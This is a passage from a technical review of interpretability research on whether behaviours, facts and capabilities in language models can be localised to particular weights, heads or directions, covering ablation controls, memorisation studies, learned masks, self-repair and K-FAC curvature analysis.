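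Turner and colleagues measure two things about each virtual weight. Its *effectiveness* is how far it moves the model's output probabilities, whether or not it moves them in the right direction. They estimate this from the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the model's predictions with the weight and without it:

effectiveness = ½ · average over the text of Varₚ(a)

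The vector a lists how much the weight contributes to each logit, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of those contributions under the model's own probabilities p. A weight that added the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, and its variance would be zero. For a weight w that feeds a single output token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)

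where s is the strength of the source, for instance 1 when the input token is "IN" and 0 when it is not. Suppose that w is 3 but the model gives token j a probability of one in a million. While the source is present, the effectiveness is 0.0000045. A weight of 1 that feeds a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. This is ½·F·w², as in pruning, except that the Fisher term F comes from the model's own probabilities instead of the correct answers. Effectiveness therefore has no sign. Turner and colleagues estimated it for every virtual weight over 537 million tokens.

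*Helpfulness* is the average change in the loss when the weight is ablated, which is the quantity that first-order scores approximate. It is positive if removal makes the predictions worse. For a weight that feeds output token j, the change at one position in the text is

log(1 − pⱼ · (1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)

No such shortcut exists for weights that feed transcoder features or control attention, so Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness only for samples of these weights.

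### A large weight that never helps

The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in one training text. But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The last term of the formula is therefore always zero, and the logarithm is always negative for a positive weight, so ablating the weight can only improve the model's predictions on this data.

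The harm is small because other parts of the model lower the logit of "utions" enough to keep its probability close to zero. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations.

The size of the weights from "IN" is only weakly related to how helpful they are. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest, but it is 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one. However, a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful.

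Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature is active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Attention adds almost exactly the opposite amounts, so the position inputs sum to a nearly constant value. Some of the most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and other blank tokens. Attention brings in similar information for a space and a line break, and these negative weights keep the feature from responding to the space.

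Effectiveness is a better guide than size, but it doesn't fully separate helpful from harmful weights. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but those at the top were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

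### Removing many weights at once

Turner and colleagues then ablated virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1. Removing the same fractions by size, smallest first, raised the loss far more. Keeping only the most effective 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made predictions much worse.

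They also sampled 7,765 weights from the whole population and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens. The average effect was positive for 47.6% of them, and 12.7% had no effect. Harmful weights were therefore common but weak, since the positive effects in the sample added up to about 13 times the negative ones. They estimated that 2.43% of the virtual weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would account for 99%. But 2.43% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

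These percentages come from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they leave out interactions between weights. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested removing weights together in a copy of Olah and colleagues' larger toy network, which has 128 inputs and 128 outputs joined by a vector of 16 numbers. They trained a mask to rank the virtual weights by how much they reduce the loss as a group, then kept the highest-ranked weights and set the rest to zero. At some levels of pruning, the loss was lower than in the intact network because the mask had left out interference weights.

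### Why the sign of an effect takes so much data

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Suppose that a weight adds 0.1 to the logit of a token that the model predicts with probability 5%, and that the token does come next 5% of the time. Ablating the weight lowers the loss by 0.0048 in the 95% of cases where another token comes next, and raises it by 0.095 in the other 5%. The loss rises by 0.00023 on average, so the weight helps on average. But individual effects vary by about a hundred times that amount, so a 95% confidence interval excludes zero only after roughly 34,000 independent occurrences of the source token. If the source token makes up one in every thousand tokens of text, the measurement needs roughly 34 million tokens.

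Turner and colleagues found the same pattern. They divided the text into batches of 16,384 tokens and plotted the effect of ablating a weight on each batch. For most of the weights they plotted, the effects spread widely on both sides of zero, even when the overall average was clearly positive. Each estimate used a billion tokens, about ten times as many as the model was trained on.

Localisation studies usually have much less text. If the 128 examples that Li and colleagues list for scoring single weights have responses of 50 tokens each, they contain 6,400 tokens, less than half of one of these batches. A set that small can identify weights with strong and consistent effects, but it may not show whether a weaker weight supports the behaviour or works against it. Taking the absolute value after averaging makes this worse, because a weight whose effect is mostly noise then looks important.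 Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging gives a more stable number, but it is closer to a measure of effectiveness than of helpfulness.

The figures from general text don't transfer directly to a narrow target set. A weight that rarely matters on web pages could have the same effect in every refusal, in which case a few dozen examples would be enough to measure it. If the researcher only cares about one prompt, there is no sampling error, because the effect on that prompt can be measured exactly. But if the researcher uses the examples to represent a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, another 128 refusals could change the sign or rank of many weights' measured effects.

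### Describing in words when a weight matters

A weight's average effect doesn't show which texts the weight matters for. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can identify those texts for single stored parameters in MLP blocks.

They studied two models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. The first has about 99% zeros, predicts Python code, and comes from *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the approach. The second has about 98% zeros, predicts simple children's stories, and comes from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). For comparison, they used Drori's dense model, which has the same architecture without the forced zeros, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary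 dense model with 70 million parameters.

They ablated each sampled nonzero weight and recorded how much the model's prediction changed at every position in a text. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the passages that accounted for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side. It wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions that return true or false at each position, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

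To test a description, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the description was true:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the intact model's loss, L_∅ is the loss with the weight ablated everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the description holds. A recovery of 1 means that the weight's whole effect occurs at the described positions. The inverse is the recovery when the weight is restored only where the description is false. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and it needs at least 0.75 to pass. A description may hold at no more than half of all positions, because otherwise "always" would achieve full recovery. A description that picked half of the positions at random would score about 0.5.

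The "import" or "from" description, for a weight in the code model, has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Many other descriptions fitted only the text the language model had used to write them, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested each one on new text, first on a single sample and then on ten more. The strictest test requires a reliably high average score over those ten samples.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
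|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract says that 12–31% of the weights in a sparse model have a single short description, which doesn't match any column of these results. The strictest test gives 10–15%. An earlier workshop version, *The Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Are Interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new sample. The stricter test more than halved the rate for the code model and reduced it to nearly zero for the dense models.

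The absolute rates also depend on the language model that writes the descriptions. Replacing Gemini with one of three other models changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. The results also depend on which tokens the descriptions can refer to. For example, one weight in the code model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while the text is still inside a string. The best description that could refer only to the current token scored −0.98, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing descriptions to refer to earlier tokens as well raised the score to 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may have equally simple roles that the allowed descriptions can't express.

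The gap between sparse and dense models comes partly from the size of the effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss (0.0001 nats or more) passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large, and tiny effects are hard to describe because much of what is measured is noise. Weights in dense models, the kind in which developers most want to locate behaviours, could therefore still have consistent roles, but the low pass rates show that the evidence for such roles depends heavily on the text. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

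### From small models to large ones

Researchers can use small models to show that interference weights exist in a trained transformer, and to get exact values for checking scores that take less compute. Small models are less informative about what proportion of weights are interference weights. Turner and colleagues' model was still improving when training ended, and it has one layer and no normalisation. Larger transformers normally rescale the residual stream by an amount that depends on the context, so the strength of the connection between two features varies from text to text.

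Measuring every virtual weight becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues suggest measuring a small number of weights exactly in large models and using the results to test scores that take less compute.

Gao and colleagues found that training a model with sparser weights reduces its abilities, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains difficult. In a post introducing the work, Gao calls sparse models extremely expensive to train and thinks developers are unlikely to ever pretrain frontier models this way. Drori replicated the main results but also presented evidence that the simple circuits extracted from sparse models may not match the computation the models perform.

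Some effects in large models are so big that a few ablations are enough to find them. Apple's *The Super Weight* reports that altering a handful of parameters can destroy a language model's ability to write coherent text. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set these parameters to zero in five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the locations published in the original research. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing a single weight in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

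In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the MLP output matrices, and nothing measurable changed. This agrees with the finding from the one-layer model that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. But they tried the two ways of choosing weights on different models, so the experiment doesn't show whether these five have no super weights or the search by size missed them.

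Super weights also complicate ablation as a test of localisation. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in every sample. If a flagged set included a super weight, ablating the set would eliminate refusals, or knowledge of the Eiffel Tower, along with the model's other abilities.

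## What removing or retraining flagged parameters shows in pretrained models

Researchers studying a pretrained model don't know in advance which weights produce a behaviour, unlike those who plant knowledge in weights they have chosen. They therefore test the flagged weights indirectly, by setting them to zero or by training only those weights to remove the behaviour. If the flagged weights are specific to the behaviour, either change should raise the loss on the target data far more than the same change to an equal number of random weights, and should raise the loss on the control data no more than the random change does.

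### Controls for an ablation test

The effect of removing flagged weights should be compared with the effect of removing random ones, because removing enough weights from any part of a network will hurt it. The random weights should also come from the same places as the flagged ones. If most of the flagged weights are in one attention block, random weights from the whole network make a weak comparison, because the block itself may be unusually important. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) remove the same share of weights from each matrix for the random comparison as for the flagged weights.

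The chosen weights should be tested on different target data from the data used to choose them, because a search over many candidate sets of weights will turn up some that look effective by chance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, chose attention heads on one set of examples and fixed the choice before measuring accuracy on another. They looked for heads whose removal *improves* a model and found some in all three models they tested. Removing at most three heads from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. A test that measures only the size of an effect, not its direction, would count these heads as important for arithmetic.

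For a single fact, the only held-out examples are other wordings of it, and for a passage that a model recites word for word, there are none.

### Memorised paragraphs

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the weights that let a model recite its training data. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model with public training data. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from that data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and let it continue with the most probable token at every step. The memorised set contained the 442 passages for which the model reproduced the other 50 tokens exactly. The non-memorised set contained the 12,422 passages for which it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens it generated.

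For 50 passages from each set, they then computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens and recorded its largest absolute value in each component. The lower six layers account for 59% of the gradient total for memorised passages and 29% for the others. Their abstract says that memorised passages have larger gradients in the lower layers, but only the share is larger. The layer totals are smaller for memorised passages in every layer, as one would expect when a model already predicts the text almost perfectly.

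To test whether the high-gradient weights matter, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to raise the loss on memorised passages, with a penalty for changing its predictions on non-memorised ones. They took ten training steps, updating all the weights, the 0.1% with the largest gradients for this objective, or a random 0.1%. The table gives the average number of tokens that matched the model's original continuation before the first difference. This number started at 50 for both sets of passages. The aim was to reduce it to 0 for memorised passages (first column) and keep it at 50 for non-memorised ones (second column).

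| Weights trained | Memorised passages | Non-memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9 | 45.1 |
| 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.8 | 45.8 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.8 | 44.9 |

Training one weight in a thousand therefore worked as well as training all of them, although the model still reproduced about 27 tokens of the average memorised passage. The comparison with random weights is less informative than it looks, because the researchers chose the weights using gradients of the same objective they then trained on. Their optimiser, Adam, initially moves every weight by about the same amount, so the objective improves fastest when the chosen weights have large gradients. Weights chosen this way would outperform random ones even if the memorised text were spread evenly through the network.

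The control passages, which were not memorised, are also easier to disturb than the memorised ones. When Stoehr and colleagues replaced one token of the prompt, the match shortened by an average of 12 tokens for memorised passages and 33 for control passages. This may explain why training random weights changed the control passages but left the memorised ones almost intact.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to replace each memorised passage with a plausible alternative. Training all the weights reduced the match with the original to 25.7 tokens, but training only the 0.1% with the largest gradients reduced it to 33.7. The number of weights that need training therefore depends on what the model should do instead of reproducing the passage.

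The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at zero) stood out in the gradients. This head attends mostly to the rarest words in the prompt. Across 1,000 passages, its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with how common the token is. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a passage by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. Their evidence for the head comes from gradients and attention patterns, but other components appeared more important when they copied activations between runs of the model.

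Later results are partly consistent with earlier ones. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating as little as 0.002% of the parameters in Pythia models can stop them reciting a sample of memorised text without raising the loss on control text. Most of these parameters are in attention layers. Ablating parameters in the input embeddings impaired both recitation and performance on the control text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports less recitation after pruning redundant attention heads in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

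The evidence conflicts on which layers are responsible for recitation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts work that points to early layers with an experiment in which switching off attention blocks in the last layers reduced recitation and preserved general performance. These findings can both be true, because a model has to recognise a passage and produce its words to recite it, and interrupting either step would stop the recitation.

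### Learned masks for small sets of facts

Bayazit and colleagues looked for weights that a model needs for a particular set of facts. They trained a mask that removes weights from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The mask minimised

1.5 · (remaining confidence on the target facts) + (change on other facts) + (change on ordinary text) + λ · (share of weights removed)

where λ rose from 2 to 3 during training. The first term is smallest when the model gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability as the answer. The next two terms measure how far its predictions on control data move from those of the intact model.

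The masks covered only the upper half of the layers, because masking the lower layers as well damaged the control facts more. They therefore can't show whether the lower layers, where the gradients for memorised passages are concentrated, also matter for the targeted facts.

Bayazit and colleagues took the target facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. They built each set by starting from one word and following its links, then turned the relations into sentences such as "A chart is a map". They measured perplexity on the last word. The table shows averages over three masks trained from different random starting points.

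| Knowledge set | Facts | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Increase, learned mask | Increase, random mask | Change on other facts, learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 11 | 1.6% | 51.9 | 62.3 | 5.8 | −2.0 |
| communication | 16 | 0.8% | 96.3 | 104.8 | 5.0 | −1.2 |
| change | 13 | 1.6% | 109.7 | 567.2 | 33.9 | 0.6 |
| statement | 16 | 1.8% | 170.2 | 152.5 | 15.6 | −0.5 |
| location | 19 | 1.0% | 198.0 | 810.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
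| representation | 12 | 1.9% | 210.7 | 221.8 | 48.8 | 2.9 |
| magnitude | 12 | 1.0% | 299.9 | 2,216.9 | 41.9 | −1.8 |
| fruit (ConceptNet) | 36 | 0.8% | 381.6 | 743.9 | 13.7 | 3.0 |
| sun (ConceptNet) | 36 | 0.8% | 387.5 | 888.4 | 29.4 | 3.2 |
| swimming (ConceptNet) | 40 | 1.0% | 517.8 | 276.8 | 19.8 | 2.3 |

For every set of facts, the learned masks raised perplexity on that set far more than random masks did, and barely affected the other facts. The size of the effect varied widely between sets, with perplexity rising to 1.5 times its original value on the swimming facts and to 8.4 times on the magnitude facts. It also varied between masks for the same set. For the change facts, one mask raised perplexity by 39 and another by 1,406.

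The location set contains statements such as "A region is a location" and "A district is a region", so it covers the meanings of words for places rather than facts about particular places, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. A perplexity of 198 means the model typically gave the right word a probability of about 0.5%. This fell to about 0.1% after the removal. GPT-2 small hardly knew these facts before the removal, so the experiment is better evidence that a small set of weights can account for a slight preference than evidence of where a model stores something it firmly knows.

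The 19 location facts also have only seven different answers. Bayazit and colleagues excluded from the control facts any fact that shared a term with a target set, so that the controls would not contradict the training objective. The control facts therefore can't show whether the model lost the relation between "district" and "region" or just became less likely to produce the word "region" in general. The ordinary text would show this only if it contained such words often enough.

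Bayazit and colleagues got similar results with larger versions of GPT-2 on the three sets they tried. For the location set, perplexity rose by 432 from 119 in GPT-2 medium, by 1,963 from 126 in GPT-2 large, and by 257 from 81 in GPT-2 XL. The random masks raised it by 56, 5 and 1 in the same three models.

They also tested 20 wordings not used in training. In GPT-2 small, perplexity rose by 492 for the communication facts, 685 for location and 916 for representation, and they conclude that the masks generalise. But even before the removal, perplexity on the target facts was much higher with these wordings than with the training wording, averaging 3,231. The increases are 15% to 28% of that average, whereas with the training wording, perplexity on the location facts became five times as high. The removal therefore seems to depend considerably on the wording.

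Bayazit and colleagues compared three masks for the same facts and found that only 3.7% of the combined weights were in all three. Masks for three different sets of facts, trained from the same starting point, had 3.6% in common. Both figures are far above what random selection would give, but masks overlapped about as much whether or not they targeted the same facts. For the same-fact masks, removing only the shared weights raised perplexity on the target facts by 8, compared with 379 for a single mask and 1,984 for all three masks combined. (The paper gives identical figures for combining masks for different sets of facts, so one of the two tables may contain a copying error.) Many different groups of weights can pass the same test, so passing it doesn't show that a group is the location of the facts.

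### Whether capabilities are easier to locate than facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that researchers can locate capabilities such as mathematics, but that methods for locating individual facts don't work. They tested three of these methods on GPT-J: scoring neurons with integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues did; causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues; and looking for a circuit, a chain of connected components.

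Their fidelity test asks whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same place. They took 1,000 facts from CounterFact, had GPT-4o write four new versions of each, and compared the results for each pair of wordings. The overlap was 37.3% for neurons, 32.7% for the top three layers from causal tracing, and 7.2% for circuits. (The paper's introduction gives 27.5%, 37.3% and 32.7% instead, but these don't match its detailed results.)

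Huang and colleagues take this as evidence against all three methods. But for neurons, 37.3% is very high compared with chance. The method flagged about 15 neurons per fact, and GPT-J has more than 450,000 in its MLPs, so two random groups would almost never share even one. Causal tracing compares less favourably with chance, because two random choices of three layers out of 28 overlap by 11% on average. Some of what the neuron scores identify evidently persists across wordings, but much of it does not.

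The reliability test checks whether intervening on the flagged parts has the expected effect. Doubling the activations of flagged neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1% of facts, but doubling those of random neurons also did so for 72.3%. Setting flagged neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4% of facts, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. These results count only the direction of the change, so the flagged neurons could still have larger effects than the random ones. A test of importance should compare the sizes of the effects. For the other two methods, Huang and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in layers that causal tracing had not flagged as in those it had, and that the circuits alone produced the right answer only 12.3% of the time.

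To locate capabilities, they averaged neuron scores over a whole dataset and kept the neurons with unusually high or low averages. They then split each dataset in two and compared the neurons found with each half. In Llama2-7B, the neurons found with the two halves of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, overlapped by 96.4%. This is much higher than the overlap for single facts, but the two tests aren't comparable, because averages over hundreds of examples will agree whenever the halves come from the same source, even if the neurons respond to the format of the questions. A fairer comparison would average the scores for one fact over hundreds of wordings.

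The ablation results show that the flagged neurons are only weakly tied to one capability. Llama2-7B scored 0% on GSM8K before any ablation, so removing its "mathematics" neurons could not lower that score. Removing them reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on emotion recognition and by 37 points on film review classification. Removing the neurons located with emotion data reduced accuracy on those two tasks slightly less, by 14 and 36 points. Removing the neurons located with programming data reduced accuracy on emotion recognition by 16 points, twice its effect on programming.

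Training the flagged neurons has the same problem. Training only the mathematics neurons on GSM8K raised GSM8K accuracy by 25 points, but training the emotion neurons on emotion data raised it by 24. Huang and colleagues describe the mathematics task as partly a test of multiple-choice skills, and guessing would give about 25% accuracy if the questions have four options, so the model may only have learned to answer in the required format.

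*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that some capabilities depend on few components. The researchers ablated random groups of attention heads, measured accuracy each time, and estimated each head's effect with a regression that favours sparse solutions. Removing five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads reduced its accuracy on GSM8K by 41 points and its average on four general benchmarks by only 1 point. Removing heads chosen with GSM8K also reduced accuracy on a separate arithmetic dataset by 60 points. Researchers have also reported that refusal behaviour depends on a small share of a model's weights.

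### When general damage looks like specific removal

Whether a removal looks specific depends on the control data. Bayazit and colleagues demonstrated this by training masks without one of the control terms. Without the term for other facts, the mask raised perplexity on the target facts by 21,141, compared with 378 for the full method on the same sets. It also raised perplexity on other facts by 1,698, but on ordinary text by only 0.2. Testing on the target facts alone would make this mask look much better than the full method. Adding only ordinary text as a control would not reveal the damage, because a mask can suppress every sentence of the form "A ___ is a ___" without affecting encyclopedia articles much.

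Bair and colleagues found heads that produce both kinds of false result. Some are universal heads, which many tasks need. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence over and over on GSM8K, and answered every question in one programming test with the same function for finding prime numbers. A test that counted only wrong answers to mathematics problems would have flagged this head as a mathematics head.

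The function of other heads is harder to identify. Bair and colleagues looked for heads behind hazardous knowledge, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced the score to about 25%, the level of guessing, and left the average on three general benchmarks intact. But removing the same head also reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of ordinary academic subjects. The researchers conclude that the head helps the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. They could tell this only because MMLU has the same format as WMDP but harmless content.

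### Components that compensate

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in which removing one attention layer made another layer contribute more to the answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. They first calculated how much a head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the result with what the direct contribution predicted:

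self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Researchers have found such compensation in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head.

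Models compensate for a removed head partly because they rescale the final vector to a standard length before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes this vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of this compensation, called self-repair, to the rescaling. Setting a head's output to zero can change the vector's length more than replacing the output with an average or with values from other text, so the head's measured importance depends partly on how the researcher ablates it.

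Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for most of the effect. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They varied the core's signal by a factor λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For most of the later components they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

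contribution = own + γ·λ

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which always pushes against the core. Suppose the core adds 5 to the margin in favour of the right verdict, and a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −2. In the intact model the counterweight contributes −1, so the margin is 4. Without the core's signal it contributes +1, so the margin is 1. Ablating the core therefore lowers the margin by 3, which understates the core's contribution of 5. The counterweight responds to the core in the same way in both cases, although it looks like a backup that switched on when the core was removed.

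Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 52 were counterweights and 16 strengthened the core's effect. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output favours words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated from attention heads and ordinary text.

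If removing flagged weights has a small effect, that doesn't show that the weights are unimportant. Comparing them with randomly chosen weights can't correct for this, since removing random weights usually has a small effect too.

### Necessary weights and stored knowledge

Even when removing weights has a large and specific effect, it shows only that the model in its current state needs them. Bair and colleagues kept the heads that were necessary for a task and removed most of the others, and the model performed poorly. Bayazit and colleagues instead trained a mask to find weights that could express the target facts by themselves. Removing those weights raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts and by 84 on other facts, so weights that can produce an answer on their own aren't necessarily specific to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research,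 adds that finding an influential component does not explain how it works.

Retraining can suggest whether a capability depends permanently on the flagged weights. Huang and colleagues set the flagged neurons in Llama2-7B to zero and trained all the others for ten passes through the data. The model reached 50.0% on recognising emotions, compared with 44.9% when they trained only the flagged neurons. On programming, it reached 46.5%, compared with 55.7% with only the flagged neurons trained. The model could therefore learn to recognise emotions without the neurons flagged for that task, but the neurons flagged for programming were harder to replace.

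Bayazit and colleagues removed weights for common-sense facts from GPT-2 small, then trained the model to answer multiple-choice questions, 363 of which needed those facts. When they trained only a new output layer for choosing answers, accuracy on these 363 questions was 14.4 points lower than for the intact model trained the same way. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. When they trained the whole model, removing the weights for the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points, and removing random weights raised it by 2.4. The removed weights could also change during this training, so the smaller drop could mean that the model relearned the facts in the same weights, learned them in other weights, or had stored them in other weights from the start.

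## Locating directions and components instead of single weights

Bayazit and colleagues trained several masks for the same facts and found that the masks had few weights in common. One possible reason is that a mechanism corresponds to a direction of a weight matrix rather than to single weights. It would then use every weight in the matrix a little and share all of them with other mechanisms.

A matrix with four weights is enough to show this. Suppose that one mechanism responds to the input (1, 1) and another to (1, −1), and that each writes out the pattern it responds to. The network stores only the sum of their matrices (semicolons separate the rows):

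[1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1] = [2 0; 0 2]

Setting weights to zero cannot remove one mechanism and leave the other intact, even though the stored matrix's two nonzero weights look like separate parts. Setting the top-left weight to zero, for example, damages both mechanisms equally. To remove only the first mechanism, a researcher has to subtract its whole matrix, which changes all four weights, including the two that were already zero.

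Each of the two mechanisms is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ·vⱼ. It reads from the direction v and writes to the direction u: given an input x, it adds u multiplied by the dot product of v and x to the output. Like the virtual weights of the one-layer model, these mechanisms can't be found by examining stored weights one at a time. Researchers have looked for them by measuring the curvature of the loss along different directions, and by training a new set of matrices that add up to the original ones.

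### Curvature along a direction: K-FAC

Computing the curvature along every direction in a matrix requires its full Hessian, a table of second derivatives with about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries for a matrix that turns 4,000 numbers into 16,000. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), designed in 2015 to speed up training, replaces this table with two much smaller ones. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses K-FAC to study memorisation, in four steps for each matrix.

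1. Run the model on general text and record the vector a that enters the matrix at each token. The average of aaᵀ is the input covariance A, a table of 4,000 × 4,000 numbers that shows which inputs tend to be large together.
2. Run the backward pass and record the vector g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's *output*. The average of ggᵀ is the gradient covariance G, a table of 16,000 × 16,000.
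3. Compute the eigenvectors of both tables. Each eigenvector v of A is an input direction, and its eigenvalue μ is the average of (v·a)². Each eigenvector u of G is an output direction, and its eigenvalue λ is the average of (u·g)².
4. Pair every u with every v. Each pair gives a rank-one direction uvᵀ, with an estimated curvature of λ·μ.

There are 64 million pairs, as many as there are weights, so the procedure amounts to describing the same matrix in new coordinates. The product λ·μ comes from the Fisher score, the average squared gradient. At a single token, the gradient for the whole matrix is gaᵀ, so the slope along uvᵀ is (u·g)·(v·a). The Fisher score for this direction is therefore

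average of (u·g)²·(v·a)² ≈ (average of (u·g)²) · (average of (v·a)²) = λ·μ

The middle step is an approximation, accurate only if the size of the input along v is unrelated to the size of the gradient along u. For example, if (v·a)² is 2 and (u·g)² is 0 on half of the tokens, and these values are swapped on the other half, the true score is 0 but K-FAC gives 1. K-FAC also ignores interactions between matrices.

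Merullo and colleagues computed these tables from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They drew the "correct" next token from the model's own predictions, so they needed no labelled examples.

### Why memorised text looks flat on average

Merullo and colleagues found memorisation in the directions where the loss curves least, although earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved. A small change to the weights involved can stop a model from reproducing a passage it has memorised exactly, so the loss on that passage jumps. The findings differ because Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large amount of text instead of measuring it on a single memorised example.

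Suppose a model has memorised 10,000 examples, each through its own direction. Each of these directions has a curvature of 100 on its own example and 0 on all the others, so its average curvature is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 on every example, so its average is 1. The grammar direction therefore ranks above the memorisation directions, with an average a hundred times higher, even though each memorised example is much more sensitive to its own direction than to the grammar direction.

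This reverses the usual use of the Fisher score. Foster and colleagues select weights with a high score on the data to be forgotten, whereas Merullo and colleagues select directions with a low score on general text. A direction with a low average score rarely matters for that text. It could serve one memorised passage, or a general skill that is seldom needed there.

They checked the link by measuring how strongly text activates the input directions. In one MLP in layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, memorised text activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23.1% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the 10% of directions with the highest curvature more strongly, by 26%.

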